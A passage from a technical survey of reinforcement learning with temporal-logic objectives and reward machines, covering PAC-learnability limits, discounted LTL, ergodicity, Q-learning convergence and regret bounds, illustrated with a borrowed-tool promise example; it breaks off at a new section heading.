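
The deadline promise is a safety formula, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired later. The eventual promise is a liveness formula, meaning that no finite sequence of events can rule out its being kept. However long an agent has kept a tool, it may still return it. The eventual promise lacks the stronger property of absolute liveness, which requires that adding a finite opening to a sequence that satisfies the formula never makes it false. The hundred-step promise is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it has been kept. That number is 103 here, since a tool borrowed at step 100 is due by step 103.

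The deadline promise expresses a history-dependent preference, since returning the next tool on time matters only if the agent has returned every earlier tool on time. This is also a weakness of the formula, because an agent with no other goal has no reason to keep later promises once it has broken one.

### From a formula to an automaton

To use a formula in learning, researchers usually translate it into an automaton that reads the labels. A common choice is a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton with some of its states marked as accepting. It accepts an endless sequence if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Two states are enough for the eventual promise:

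| Automaton state | After "borrowed" | After "returned" | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing owed (accepting) | tool owed | nothing owed | nothing owed |
| tool owed | tool owed | nothing owed | tool owed |

If the agent returns every tool, the automaton keeps coming back to "nothing owed". If the agent keeps a tool forever, the automaton stays in "tool owed" and rejects the sequence. For the deadline promise, we can reuse the five memory states of the reward machine and mark all of them except "broken" as accepting.

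For formulas such as "F G up", the automaton also has to guess when the pendulum has come up for the last time. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) describes a standard solution, which is to let the agent make the guess as an extra action. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

The learner then works on the product process of the world and the automaton. But it no longer maximises an expected sum of rewards. The value of a policy π is now its satisfaction probability:

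V(π) = Pr(the sequence of labels satisfies the formula, if the agent follows π)

Suppose the agent is one location from the owner's door with two steps left, and each move succeeds 80% of the time. If it has no other promises to keep, its highest probability of satisfying the deadline promise is 0.8. For the eventual promise, the probability is 1, because the agent can keep trying until it succeeds.

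This measure is all or nothing, which can lead to odd results. If one return in a hundred is late despite the agent's best efforts, the chance of keeping a hundred promises in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of keeping infinitely many is zero. An agent that never borrows satisfies the deadline promise with probability 1, so the formula favours never borrowing. If we add a requirement to keep borrowing, every policy scores zero, and a careful agent scores no better than a careless one. A reward machine that subtracted 10 points for each late return would give the careful agent a higher score.

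### Why rewards are not an easy substitute

Existing guarantees would apply if we could turn every formula into rewards. But Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this is impossible with discounted rewards, even for a formula as simple as "F returned". Suppose the agent can return the tool by courier or by drop box. The courier delivers it at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses it. The drop box delivers it with probability 0.01 at each attempt and otherwise jams, in which case the agent can take the tool out and try again. The drop box is better, because the tool is certain to reach the owner eventually if the agent keeps trying. But if delivery earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9, the courier has an expected discounted reward of 0.81 and the drop box only about 0.08.

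A higher discount factor would fix this example, but an even slower drop box would bring the problem back. Alur and colleagues show that if the designer must choose a reward without knowing the probabilities, no single reward works for all of them, even one that depends on the whole history.

Long-run average rewards can do better, but only with memory. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Under a Markovian reward, a car that visits once and then stays away has the same long-run average as one that never visits, because a single trip doesn't change the average. A reward machine that counts the visits (none, one or more) can give a point per step only while the count is one. Le and colleagues prove that every LTL formula has a suitable average-reward machine,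 provided the machine's inputs include states and actions as well as labels. But average rewards aren't PAC-learnable in general either, so this translation doesn't provide a PAC guarantee.

### Which formulas a learner can learn

Yang and colleagues call a formula PAC-learnable if a single algorithm works for every finite decision process and every way of labelling its states. After N samples, the algorithm must output a policy π with

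Pr( V(π) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

for any ε above 0 and any δ between 0 and 1. V* is the best possible satisfaction probability, and N must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Their theorem is that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. In other words, there must be a fixed horizon H such that any two sequences that agree for the first H steps either both satisfy the formula or both violate it.

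The hundred-step promise is therefore PAC-learnable, but the eventual promise and the deadline promise are not. This is true even though the definition lets the learner reset the world at any time, use memory in its policy, and make mistakes during learning without penalty. The theorem holds even for learners that can try any action in any state without having to travel there. The difficulty does not come from irreversible mistakes during learning.

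The proof uses two processes that are mirror images of each other. In terms of the tool, suppose the agent has two drop boxes, A and B:

| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | delivers the tool with probability p | destroys the tool with probability p |
| World 2 | destroys the tool with probability p | delivers the tool with probability p |

Otherwise the box jams and the agent can try again. In World 1, an agent that always uses box A is certain to return the tool eventually, however small p is, while one that always uses box B is certain to destroy it. In World 2, the reverse is true.

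Whichever boxes the agent uses, one of them eventually takes the tool, and that box delivers it in exactly one of the two worlds. Every policy therefore satisfies

V₁(π) + V₂(π) = 1

where V₁ and V₂ are its satisfaction probabilities in the two worlds. The best possible value is 1 in both worlds, so no policy can be within ε of the best in both if ε is below ½.

To find out which world it is in, the learner has to see a box deliver or destroy a tool at least once. The probability of seeing this in N attempts is at most

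1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a billion, this is about 0.001 for a million attempts. In the other 99.9% of cases, the learner has seen only jams, which are equally likely in both worlds, so it can do no better than guess. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

which is about 1.6 billion attempts for δ = 0.1. The learner could make that many attempts if it knew p. But a PAC guarantee must fix N without knowing p, and for any N there is a p small enough to defeat it.

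The deadline promise fails for a similar reason. Suppose one route to the owner's door is always on time and another makes the agent late once in a billion trips. After a million trips on each, the learner has probably seen no delay on either. But an agent that takes the risky route forever is certain to be late eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0, compared with 1 for the safe route. For the hundred-step promise, the risky route causes a delay with probability at most one in ten million, so either route is good enough for any reasonable ε.

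To extend the proof to every formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues look for a loop that decides the formula if repeated forever, but whose result a different ending could still reverse after any finite number of rounds. For the eventual promise, the loop is keeping the tool. Keeping it forever violates the formula, but the agent can still return it after any finite delay. For the deadline promise, the loop is borrowing the tool and returning it on time, and a single late return reverses the result. Yang and colleagues build two worlds around such a loop, with a rare exit of unknown probability, and the same lower bound follows.

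A finite horizon makes the number of samples the learner needs finite, but that number can grow with the horizon. An owner who doesn't need a promise to be kept forever could use a formula with a horizon of a billion trips, which is finitary and would cover any working life. Over a billion trips, though, the risky route makes the agent late at least once with probability 63%, so the learner again has to detect a one-in-a-billion event.

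It can also be very large for modest horizons. To show that finitary formulas are learnable, Yang and colleagues turn the formula into an automaton, pay one point when it accepts, and apply a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most of the order of

SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε

where S counts the states of the product process. For the hundred-step promise, the automaton needs about 500 states, because it has to track five memory states over 103 steps. With ten locations, four actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10¹⁷ samples. This is a worst-case figure, and it ignores the savings available to a learner that knows the automaton's rules.

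Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, each combining one of five ways of turning formulas into rewards with one of three learning methods. One task used mirror-image worlds like those above, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the other used a small grid with squares that trapped the agent. They estimated how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best after different numbers of samples. With enough samples, the success rate rose from 0 to 1, but the number needed for a 90% success rate increased sharply as p fell. The theoretical minimum for the mirror-image worlds rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. The proof shows that every possible algorithm has this problem, and the experiments confirm it for algorithms that people actually use.

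Alur and colleagues independently proved at about the same time that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety formulas. Their proof needs only one unlearnable safety formula, whereas Yang and colleagues prove that every formula that isn't finitary is unlearnable. Alur and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of robustness. An arbitrarily small change in a transition probability can turn a policy that is certain to satisfy a safety formula into one that is certain to violate it. Discounted rewards are robust because a small enough change in the probabilities has only a small effect on a policy's value.

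### Keeping the formula and assuming more about the world

One way around the theorem is to keep the guarantee and give the learner extra information. Several algorithms, beginning with one published by Brázdil and colleagues in 2014, assume that the learner knows a minimum transition probability, meaning that every possible outcome of an action occurs with at least that probability. If the minimum is 0.01, the learner can rule out an outcome with 99.9% confidence after 688 attempts without seeing it, since 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just under 0.001.

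This doesn't change the meaning of the promise, but someone has to know the probability of the rarest possible accident, and ordinary experience provides the least evidence about it. If the true probability is lower than the assumed minimum, the learner may wrongly conclude that an accident is impossible, and its data may not reveal the mistake. A later algorithm by Ashok and colleagues is more informative because it reports how close to optimal its policy is after a given amount of time. However, Yang and colleagues note that the reported margin can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

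Perez and colleagues use a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy, the agent eventually enters a closed region, a set of states where it stays and keeps revisiting every state. T is the number of steps that the slowest memoryless policy on the product process needs to visit every state of such a region twice with probability at least 1 − ε. After T steps, the agent has probably settled into its long-run behavior.

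Their algorithm explores like R-MAX, except that it treats untested actions as certain to satisfy the formula instead of as highly rewarding. It follows the resulting policy for T steps from the start, updates its estimates and repeats. It stops once it has tried often enough everything the policy can reach in T steps. With high probability, the final policy is within 6ε of the best. The number of samples is polynomial in T and the usual quantities.

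The promise again keeps its meaning, but T depends on the very probabilities that cause the trouble. On the route that makes the agent late once in a billion trips, the closed region is the one in which the promise is already broken. Reaching it with probability 0.9 takes about 2.3 billion trips, so T must be at least that large. Perez and colleagues also show how to calculate an upper limit on T from a known minimum transition probability:

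T ≤ 2S · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^S)

This can be far too high to use. For a process with 26 states (as in the reachable part of the borrowed-tool example), a minimum probability of 0.2 and ε = 0.1, it is about 2 × 10²⁰ steps.

A learner can also do without such information if it needs a guarantee only in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) studies the goal of reaching a given set of states, which is the core of the problem for every LTL formula. At each stage k, its algorithm guesses that the minimum transition probability is 1/2ᵏ and learns a policy based on that guess. If the guess is no higher than the true minimum, the policy is within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. For a true minimum of one in a billion, the guess is low enough from stage 30 onwards.

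Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many of the later stages fail, and after some stage every policy the algorithm outputs is optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues contrast this with a regret guarantee by Majumdar and colleagues, which allows infinitely many suboptimal policies. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove convergence for a simpler algorithm that resembles Q-learning and doesn't estimate the transition probabilities. It requires that the agent can't stay forever anywhere except in a final state.

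These algorithms keep the specification exactly as written and assume little about the world. But they need a simulator that can be reset to the start, and the user never finds out whether the learner has made its last mistake.

### Letting the distant future count for less

The alternative is to change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a general condition under which an objective can be learned. An objective assigns a score to every infinite sequence. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two sequences that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that every such objective is PAC-learnable, in a sense that doesn't require the number of samples to be polynomial. If a program can compute the score to any desired accuracy,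 the objective is uniformly continuous, and the program can be used to find H and construct a learning algorithm.

Discounted reward machines meet this condition. With penalties of up to 10 points and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after step 66 changes the total by less than 0.1, so the learner can ignore later steps and solve a 66-step task. But the general proof uses the full history as the state, which creates too many states to handle. The theorem is therefore useful for finding out whether an objective is learnable, but not for learning it.

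An objective can be learnable without being continuous. For example, an objective that gives 0 to one particular endless pattern and 1 to everything else isn't continuous, but it is trivial to learn if no finite process can produce the pattern by acting at random. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that is learnable for this kind of reason.

The deadline promise isn't continuous, because two sequences can agree for a million steps and still get scores of 1 and 0 if the agent is late at the next step in only one of them. To make it continuous, a late return has to count for less and less the further in the future it happens. The hundred-step promise does this abruptly, since a tool borrowed at step 101 doesn't count at all.

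Discounted LTL does it gradually. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, give each operator a discount factor λ below 1. "Eventually returned" is then worth λⁿ if the agent returns the tool after n steps, which arguably improves on the eventual promise, because the owner would rather have the tool back sooner. But "always on time" is worth 1 − λⁿ if the first late return comes after n steps. With λ = 0.99, this gives:

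| First late return | Value of "always on time" |
|---|---|
| after 10 steps | 0.10 |
| after 100 steps | 0.63 |
| after 500 steps | 0.99 |
| never | 1 |

An agent that breaks its promise after 500 steps loses less than 1% of the value, even though the person it lets down has as strong a claim as someone let down on the first day.

Discounting can even make a betrayal part of the best plan. Suppose the owner wants a shelf finished eventually and every tool returned on time, but the agent can finish the shelf only by returning a tool late. In ordinary LTL, no course of events satisfies both conditions, so all of them score zero. Discounted LTL gives the combination the lower of the two scores. If the agent finishes the shelf and is late at step k, the score is

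min(λᵏ, 1 − λᵏ)

which is highest when λᵏ is about ½. With λ = 0.99, the best policy is to keep every promise for 69 steps and then break one.

To follow this policy, the agent has to count to 69, or to 693 if λ = 0.999. Alur and colleagues prove that if all the operators share one discount factor, a reward machine can reproduce the scores exactly, so finite memory is enough. If the discount factors differ, the best policy may need infinite memory, much as Pitis found for aims that discount the future at different rates. In either case, every discounted formula is PAC-learnable.

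Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL in 2017, in which operators expire at random. If "always on time" has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, it lasts about a hundred steps on average, and only a late return before it expires violates it. The chance that it has not expired after 500 steps is below 1%, so a late return at that point matters as little as it does in discounted LTL. Yang and colleagues (2023) prove that geometric LTL formulas are also PAC-learnable.

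Other methods use discounting only to approximate the original formula. They turn the formula into rewards with adjustable discount factors, and if those factors are close enough to 1, the best policy for the rewards is also best for the formula. Yang and colleagues prove that one such objective is PAC-learnable for any fixed setting of the discount factors, and say that the same approach works for several others. But how close to 1 the factors must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In the example of the courier and the drop box, a single discount factor has to exceed about 0.999 before the drop box is the better choice. If the box delivered only once in a billion attempts, the discount factor would have to be within about one nine-billionth of 1.

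## Ergodicity and the regret bounds that rest on it

The impossibility results for temporal logic hold even for learners that can reset the environment at will. A learner that cannot reset also needs a way to return, after a bad step, to states where it can earn high rewards. Most regret bounds assume that such a way exists, and researchers often call this assumption ergodicity. The word can also mean that the average reward over one long run equals the average over many runs. We call the *process* ergodic when the learner keeps reaching every state, and the *rewards* ergodic when the two averages agree.

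### Which states a learner can return to

Small changes to the example of the machine that can break down illustrate the main classes of decision process. Arrows show possible moves, and "policy" here means a stationary policy.

| Class | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy keeps visiting every state | The machine has no gentle setting, and the owner always repairs it: sound → sound or broken; broken → sound |
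| Unichain | Every policy ends up in a single region, wherever it starts | The machine also has a gentle setting, so one policy ends up in sound → sound and never sees "broken" again |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy gets from one to the other | The owner can also leave a broken machine alone: sound ⇄ broken, and either state can last forever |
| Weakly communicating | The same, apart from states that every policy leaves for good | The machine arrives in a crate: crate → sound ⇄ broken |
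| Multichain | Nothing | Nobody can repair the machine: sound → broken, with no way back |

Every ergodic process is both unichain and communicating, and every unichain or communicating process is weakly communicating. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019) also requires that no policy in an ergodic process moves through the states in a fixed cycle.

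In *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024) describe a simple test for whether a process communicates. A learner chooses actions at random, giving every action some chance in every state, and the process communicates if and only if this learner keeps returning to every state. They also point out how narrow the unichain class is. A robot that can wait forever in either of two rooms falls outside it, even though the robot can move between the rooms at any time.

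In a weakly communicating process, the best long-run average reward g* is the same from every starting state, because the learner can always reach the best region. In a multichain process, g* can depend on the starting state. For example, if a machine can't be repaired, g* is 1 when it starts out working and 0 when it starts out broken.

### One long life and the average over many

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, are concerned with rewards. Under a fixed policy, rewards are ergodic in the long run if

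E[rₜ] for large t = (r₁ + … + r_T)/T for large T, with probability 1

The left side averages over many lives at one late step, and the right side averages over time within a single life. If the two averages differ, a policy that looks good on average may be bad for almost every agent that follows it.

Their opening example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, but a robot that always goes direct is certain to be destroyed eventually and then earns nothing. The example is a problem for single-trip averages more than for expected values in general, because the safe route has the higher expected total over any fixed number of trips that is 23 or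 more.

Their coin game is harder to explain away. An agent starts with 100 points and stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth on a fair coin in every round. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40% of it. If the agent stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But one head and one tail together multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so typical wealth changes by a factor of √0.9 per round, a loss of about 5%. If the agent stakes a quarter, one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so typical wealth grows by about 0.6% per round. That is the best typical growth any fixed stake can achieve. After 100 rounds:

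| Stake | Average wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 13,150 | 0.5 |
| half | 1,181 | 100 |
| a quarter | 346 | 186 |

Only about 14% of the agents that stake everything are ahead after 100 rounds, and a few enormous winners account for the high average. Baumann and colleagues note that switching to the long-run average criterion doesn't help, because it also takes an expectation over lives. They report that agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, did better than agents that staked everything but still ended up with less than they started with.

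Whether to maximise expected wealth or typical growth is a choice of aim. Someone who ran thousands of agents and pooled their winnings after every round would be right to stake everything, because the pool would grow by about 5% per round. A single agent with no one to share its losses has good reason to stake a quarter of its wealth. It can do so by using the change in the logarithm of its wealth as its reward. For a stake of α, that change is log(1 + 0.5α) or log(1 − 0.4α) whatever the agent's wealth, so the new reward is Markovian. Baumann and colleagues describe a method that estimates a suitable transformation from data, and an agent using it learned to win the game. They also describe two other methods, but researchers have tried all three only on fairly simple tasks.

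Baumann and colleagues also remark that rewards are generally non-ergodic when they depend on earlier rewards, as in the coin game. Some such rewards are ergodic, though, and even a small reward machine can produce one, so the problem does not affect every reward machine.

Suppose a shop pays a courier a bonus of 1 for a delivery, but never twice in a row, and an order arrives at each step with probability ½. The reward machine needs two memory states:

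| Memory state | If an order arrives | If not |
|---|---|---|
| no bonus last time | earn 1, go to "bonus last time" | earn 0, stay |
| bonus last time | earn 0, go to "no bonus last time" | earn 0, go to "no bonus last time" |

The courier is in "no bonus last time" two-thirds of the time, so it earns ⅓ per step in the long run. A large group of couriers also averages ⅓ each at any late step. The two averages agree even though each reward depends on the previous one. This follows from a theorem in the same paper that a policy's rewards are ergodic in the long run if the policy produces a unichain process with finitely many states and no fixed cycle.

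The coin game differs because wealth can take infinitely many values. Adding wealth to the state makes the reward Markovian, but wealth never settles into a stable pattern, so the theorem still doesn't apply.

Finite memory isn't sufficient either. If the agent can never leave some memory state, such as "broken" for the borrowed tool, two lives under the same policy can diverge permanently. A poor policy can also cause this when the product process communicates. If the owner runs a sound machine gently and leaves a broken one alone, machines that start sound earn 1 per step forever and those that start broken earn 0. But a communicating product process always has an optimal policy under which every life earns a long-run average of g* with probability 1. The learner follows a policy that earns g* within some region, and heads for that region from everywhere else.

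### When Q-learning converges

The convergence theorem for ordinary, discounted Q-learning holds in any finite process. It requires the learner to update its estimate for every state and action infinitely often, with learning rates αₙ that satisfy

Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞

The infinite sum lets the estimates move as far as necessary, and the finite sum makes the effect of random noise shrink to zero. A rate of 1/n satisfies both conditions.

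These conditions don't include communication, but a learner that updates only from its own steps can keep updating its estimate for a state only if it keeps returning to that state. If the machine can't be repaired, the learner stops learning about running it hard as soon as it breaks. The theorem therefore needs either resets or a way for the learner to return to the states it leaves.

Differential Q-learning maximises the long-run average instead of a discounted sum. It keeps an estimate R̄ of the best average reward, g*, as well as the table Q. After each step it computes how much better things went than expected,

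d = r − R̄ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and then adjusts both estimates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · d  R̄ ← R̄ + η · α · d

where η is a positive constant. Wan and colleagues prove that it converges with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The process is weakly communicating, so there is a single g* for R̄ to approach.
- The learning rates satisfy the two sums above. All state-action pairs use one common sequence that falls smoothly, such as 1/n, where n counts the updates of the pair in question.
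- The number of updates of each pair, divided by the number of steps, stays above some positive level in the long run.
- The updates of different pairs are spread evenly over time.

The conditions on updates are stricter than those for discounted Q-learning. A learner that tries an action only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on tries it infinitely often, which is enough for discounted Q-learning but not here, because the share of steps on which it tries the action falls to zero. Wan and colleagues explain that uneven updates are harder to control because the average-reward update, unlike the discounted one, generally does not shrink errors in the estimates.

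The condition on the process has weakened over time. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) introduced the algorithm with a convergence proof that assumes a communicating process. According to Wan and colleagues, that proof also requires the correct values to be unique up to an added constant. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) points out that a learner in a weakly communicating process eventually leaves the extra states, such as the crate, and never returns.

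Uniqueness can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for staying in either of two rooms and nothing for a step spent moving between them. The equations for the best average then hold whenever the values of the two rooms differ by at most 1. Wan and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the set of correct solutions, though not necessarily a single one. Choosing the best-rated action under any of these solutions still gives an optimal policy.

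With a reward machine, these conditions apply to the product process, whose states include the memory state. Counterfactual experiences can supply updates for memory states that the learner doesn't revisit, but if the best average reward depends on a memory state that the agent can never leave, there is still no single g* for differential Q-learning to estimate.

### Optimism and the diameter

Unlike a convergence theorem, a regret bound has to take account of how long it takes to recover from a bad step. Jaksch and colleagues measure this by the diameter,

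D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of the expected number of steps from s to s′, travelling as fast as possible

The repairable machine has a diameter of 2, because breaking it by running it hard takes two steps on average and repairing it takes one. In a row of ten locations where each move succeeds 80% of the time, getting from one end to the other takes 9/0.8, or about 11, steps on average. The diameter is finite exactly when the process is communicating.

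Their algorithm, UCRL2, handles uncertainty by optimism. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the average reward and the transition probabilities for each state and action from all the steps so far.
2. Find the set of all decision processes that are plausible given these data. For a pair tried N times, the margins of error shrink in proportion to 1/√N.
3. Among all plausible processes and all policies, find the combination with the highest long-run average reward.
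4. Follow that policy until the number of times the learner has tried some pair has doubled, then start again from step 1.

Jaksch and colleagues call each round an episode, but the world doesn't return to a starting state between rounds.

With high probability, the real process is among the plausible ones, so the average reward that the learner predicts is at least about g*. If the policy earns that much, there is little or no regret. If it earns less, the learner's estimates for some action it is now taking must be wrong, and the new data reduce that error. A learner that underestimated an untried action might never try it, and so never correct the estimate.

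The diameter, D, limits how much such errors can distort estimates of future reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most total reward the learner can expect over the next 1,000 steps differs by at most D between any two states. From the worse state, the learner could travel to the better one in at most D steps on average and then act as if it had started there, missing at most D in expected reward. An error in the probability of reaching one state instead of another therefore changes the estimate of future reward by at most that error times D.

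Adding up these errors gives the regret bound. The error for a pair tried N times is proportional to 1/√N, so its errors over those N tries add up to about √N. The total over all SA pairs is largest when the learner spreads its T steps evenly, which gives √(SAT). Multiplying by D, and by a further √S for the difficulty of estimating S probabilities at once, gives D·S·√(AT). The full result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

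Regret(T) ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

For the two-state repairable machine, with rewards halved to lie between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1, the worst-case regret bound after a million steps is about 770,000. The learner would lose less than that by earning nothing, so the bound guarantees nothing useful over the first million steps. After a billion steps, the bound is about 29 million, or 0.03 per step.

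Jaksch and colleagues also prove that some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. For any algorithm, and any S, A ≥ 10, D ≥ 20 log_A S and T ≥ DSA, there is a process on which its expected regret is at least

0.015 · √(D · S · A · T)

With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 10,000 and a million steps, this bound is 15,000, or 0.015 per step. If the diameter and the number of steps both grow tenfold, so does the bound, and the bound per step stays the same. So no algorithm can guarantee that its loss per step will shrink by a given time unless we limit the diameter.

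Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCRL2's bound is √(DS) times higher than this minimum. Later algorithms have reduced the gap, but they have drawbacks. Wei and colleagues list one by Zhang and Ji that matches the minimum but has no efficient implementation. Bourel and colleagues cite a practical algorithm by Boone and Zhang that also achieves the minimum rate, but its bound has an extra term of S^(5/2) · T^(9/20). For 100 states and a billion steps, that term alone is about 1.1 billion, more than the total reward available.

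Some algorithms replace the diameter with the span, which is the difference in value between the best and worst states under an optimal policy. The span is never larger than the diameter and can be much smaller, for instance if one state is very hard to reach but no better than the others. The span is usually unknown in advance. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that any algorithm that achieves the best rate for long runs without prior knowledge of the span must have a start-up loss that grows at least with the span's square.

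Stronger assumptions about which states the learner can reach also improve the regret bounds of simpler algorithms. UCRL2 stores a full model of the world, whereas a "model-free" algorithm such as Q-learning stores only values. Wei and colleagues give a model-free algorithm for weakly communicating processes whose regret grows as T^(2/3). It learns with an artificial discount factor of 1 − 1/H, which distorts the objective and adds about T/H to the total regret. Learning adds about √(HT). Setting H to T^(1/3) makes both terms T^(2/3). For ergodic processes, where every policy keeps visiting every state, a different model-free algorithm reduces the regret to √T. Over a million steps, ignoring all other factors, this lowers the average regret per step from 0.01 to 0.001. Wei and colleagues also cite Bartlett and Tewari for the claim that low regret is impossible in general without weak communication.

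### Regret bounds with a reward machine

We can run UCRL2 on a product process without changing it, provided that the product process communicates. But UCRL2, like R-MAX, then relearns how the world works for each memory state. With O world states, Q memory states and a product diameter D×, its bound grows as

D× · Q · O · √(AT)

Bourel and colleagues avoid this repetition with an algorithm called UCRL-PRM. Like QR-MAX, it keeps separate counts for the world and the memory, and combines them into a set of plausible product processes. The learner doesn't need to know the machine's transition probabilities. Finding the best policy over the exact set would mean optimising over products of two unknown probabilities, which is NP-hard in general, so UCRL-PRM uses a slightly larger set that is easier to search. Because the larger set contains the exact one, the algorithm remains optimistic.

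If at most E labels matter in any memory state, the bound for one version of UCRL-PRM grows as

D× · √((Q²E + O²A) · T)

The bound now adds separate terms for the world and the memory instead of multiplying their sizes. With 100 world states, 4 actions, 9 memory states and 5 labels, the factor in front of D×√T falls from 9 × 100 × √4 = 1,800 to √(405 + 40,000), or about 201. Because the bound on loss per step shrinks as 1/√T, making this factor about nine times smaller means the bound reaches the same level in about 1/80 as many steps.

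Both bounds still contain D×, and adding memory can make it much larger than the diameter of the world. Bourel and colleagues describe a machine whose Q memory states form a ring, and the agent can move one place at a time in either direction. The labels that cause these moves occur only in one of two world states, and switching between the world states takes 1/x steps on average. With 100 memory states and x = 0.1, the diameter of the product process is about 501 steps, compared with about 10 for the world itself.

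For machines whose memory follows a fixed rule, they prove a bound that depends mainly on the travel time between the memory states that can come next, which is smaller than the full diameter. This travel time matters because an error about the world can mislead the learner only about which memory state comes next. In the ring, these states are close neighbours, and the longest journey between them takes about 21 steps instead of 501. The full diameter still appears in the bound, but in a term that doesn't grow with the number of world states.

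Bourel and colleagues also prove that the regret of any algorithm must grow at least as fast as √(D× · O · A · T) in the worst case, even if the learner knows the machine and its rewards. The number of memory states doesn't appear directly in this formula, but D× is at least six times that number in the processes they construct, so a larger memory still slows learning.

All these results assume that the product process communicates. The assumption is reasonable for tasks that repeat, such as their example of a robot that collects a basket of laundry and an access card, washes the clothes, puts everything back and starts again. It is false for the borrowed tool, because no label leads out of the "broken" state.

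Working in episodes removes the need for the assumption. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, study a learner that knows the reward machine and restarts after every H steps, with both the world and the memory back at a starting point. Their algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, is also optimistic. For each possible next world state, it uses the known machine to average over the memory states that could follow. Only the next world state then remains uncertain. Its regret grows as

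√(H · O · A · T) + H² · O² · A^(3/2) + H · √T

ignoring constants and logarithms. The main term doesn't depend on the number of memory states, whereas a general-purpose algorithm on the product process can't do better than √(H · Q · O · A · T) in the worst case. With nine memory states, that is three times as much.

The main term also matches the theoretical minimum, but only for very long runs. Lin and Zhang require T to be at least H³O³A², which is 16 trillion steps for 100 world states, 4 actions and episodes of 100 steps. In shorter runs, the middle term can dominate, and its constant in the full bound is 2,500.

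They also show that a learner can explore without any reward, then use the data to plan for whatever reward it later receives, even one that depends on the entire history. This works because only the reward depends on the past. If the learner's estimates of the transition probabilities are accurate in the situations that a policy often visits, its estimate of that policy's total reward is accurate too, however the reward is calculated. The learner needs at most on the order of O⁵A³H²G²/ε² exploratory episodes when ε is small, where G is the largest possible total reward. With 10 world states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, G = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 64 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result also assumes that the learner can find a nearly optimal policy once it knows the reward, which may be very hard when the reward can't be computed from a compact summary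 of the history.

QR-MAX, which dates from December 2025, has a discounted PAC guarantee instead of a regret bound. Trapasso and colleagues prove it by linking bad steps to gaps in the learner's knowledge. If the current policy is more than ε below the best, it must have a probability of at least

p = ε(1 − γ)/(2R_max)

of reaching something unfamiliar within the next H steps, where R_max is the largest reward and H is the number of steps before discounting makes the rest negligible. If the learner needs U observations in total before everything is familiar, the number of bad steps is at most of the order of HU/p. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and rewards up to 1, H is 53 and p is 0.005, so each observation still needed can cost about 10,600 bad steps.

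U is also far larger in the proof than in practice, because the accuracy the proof requires would take millions of visits to each pair of world state and action, while the experiments used 39. In practice, QR-MAX's optimistic exploration matters more than the bound. In one maze, a nearby coffee machine led to a reward of 1 and a more distant one to 1,000. QR-MAX took about 20,000 steps to find the best policy. A Q-learning method that knew the reward machine but didn't explore optimistically took about 9.9 million, because it kept returning to the nearby coffee machine.

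Because this guarantee, like the earlier PAC guarantees, judges the learner from its present state, it holds even if the product process doesn't communicate.

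## How remembering the past can create traps

The regret bounds for reward machines assume that the agent can get from any combination of world state and memory state to any other. This assumption fails if a memory state is permanent, even when the agent can revisit every place in the world. An example with two locations and one promise shows this.

### Two places and one promise

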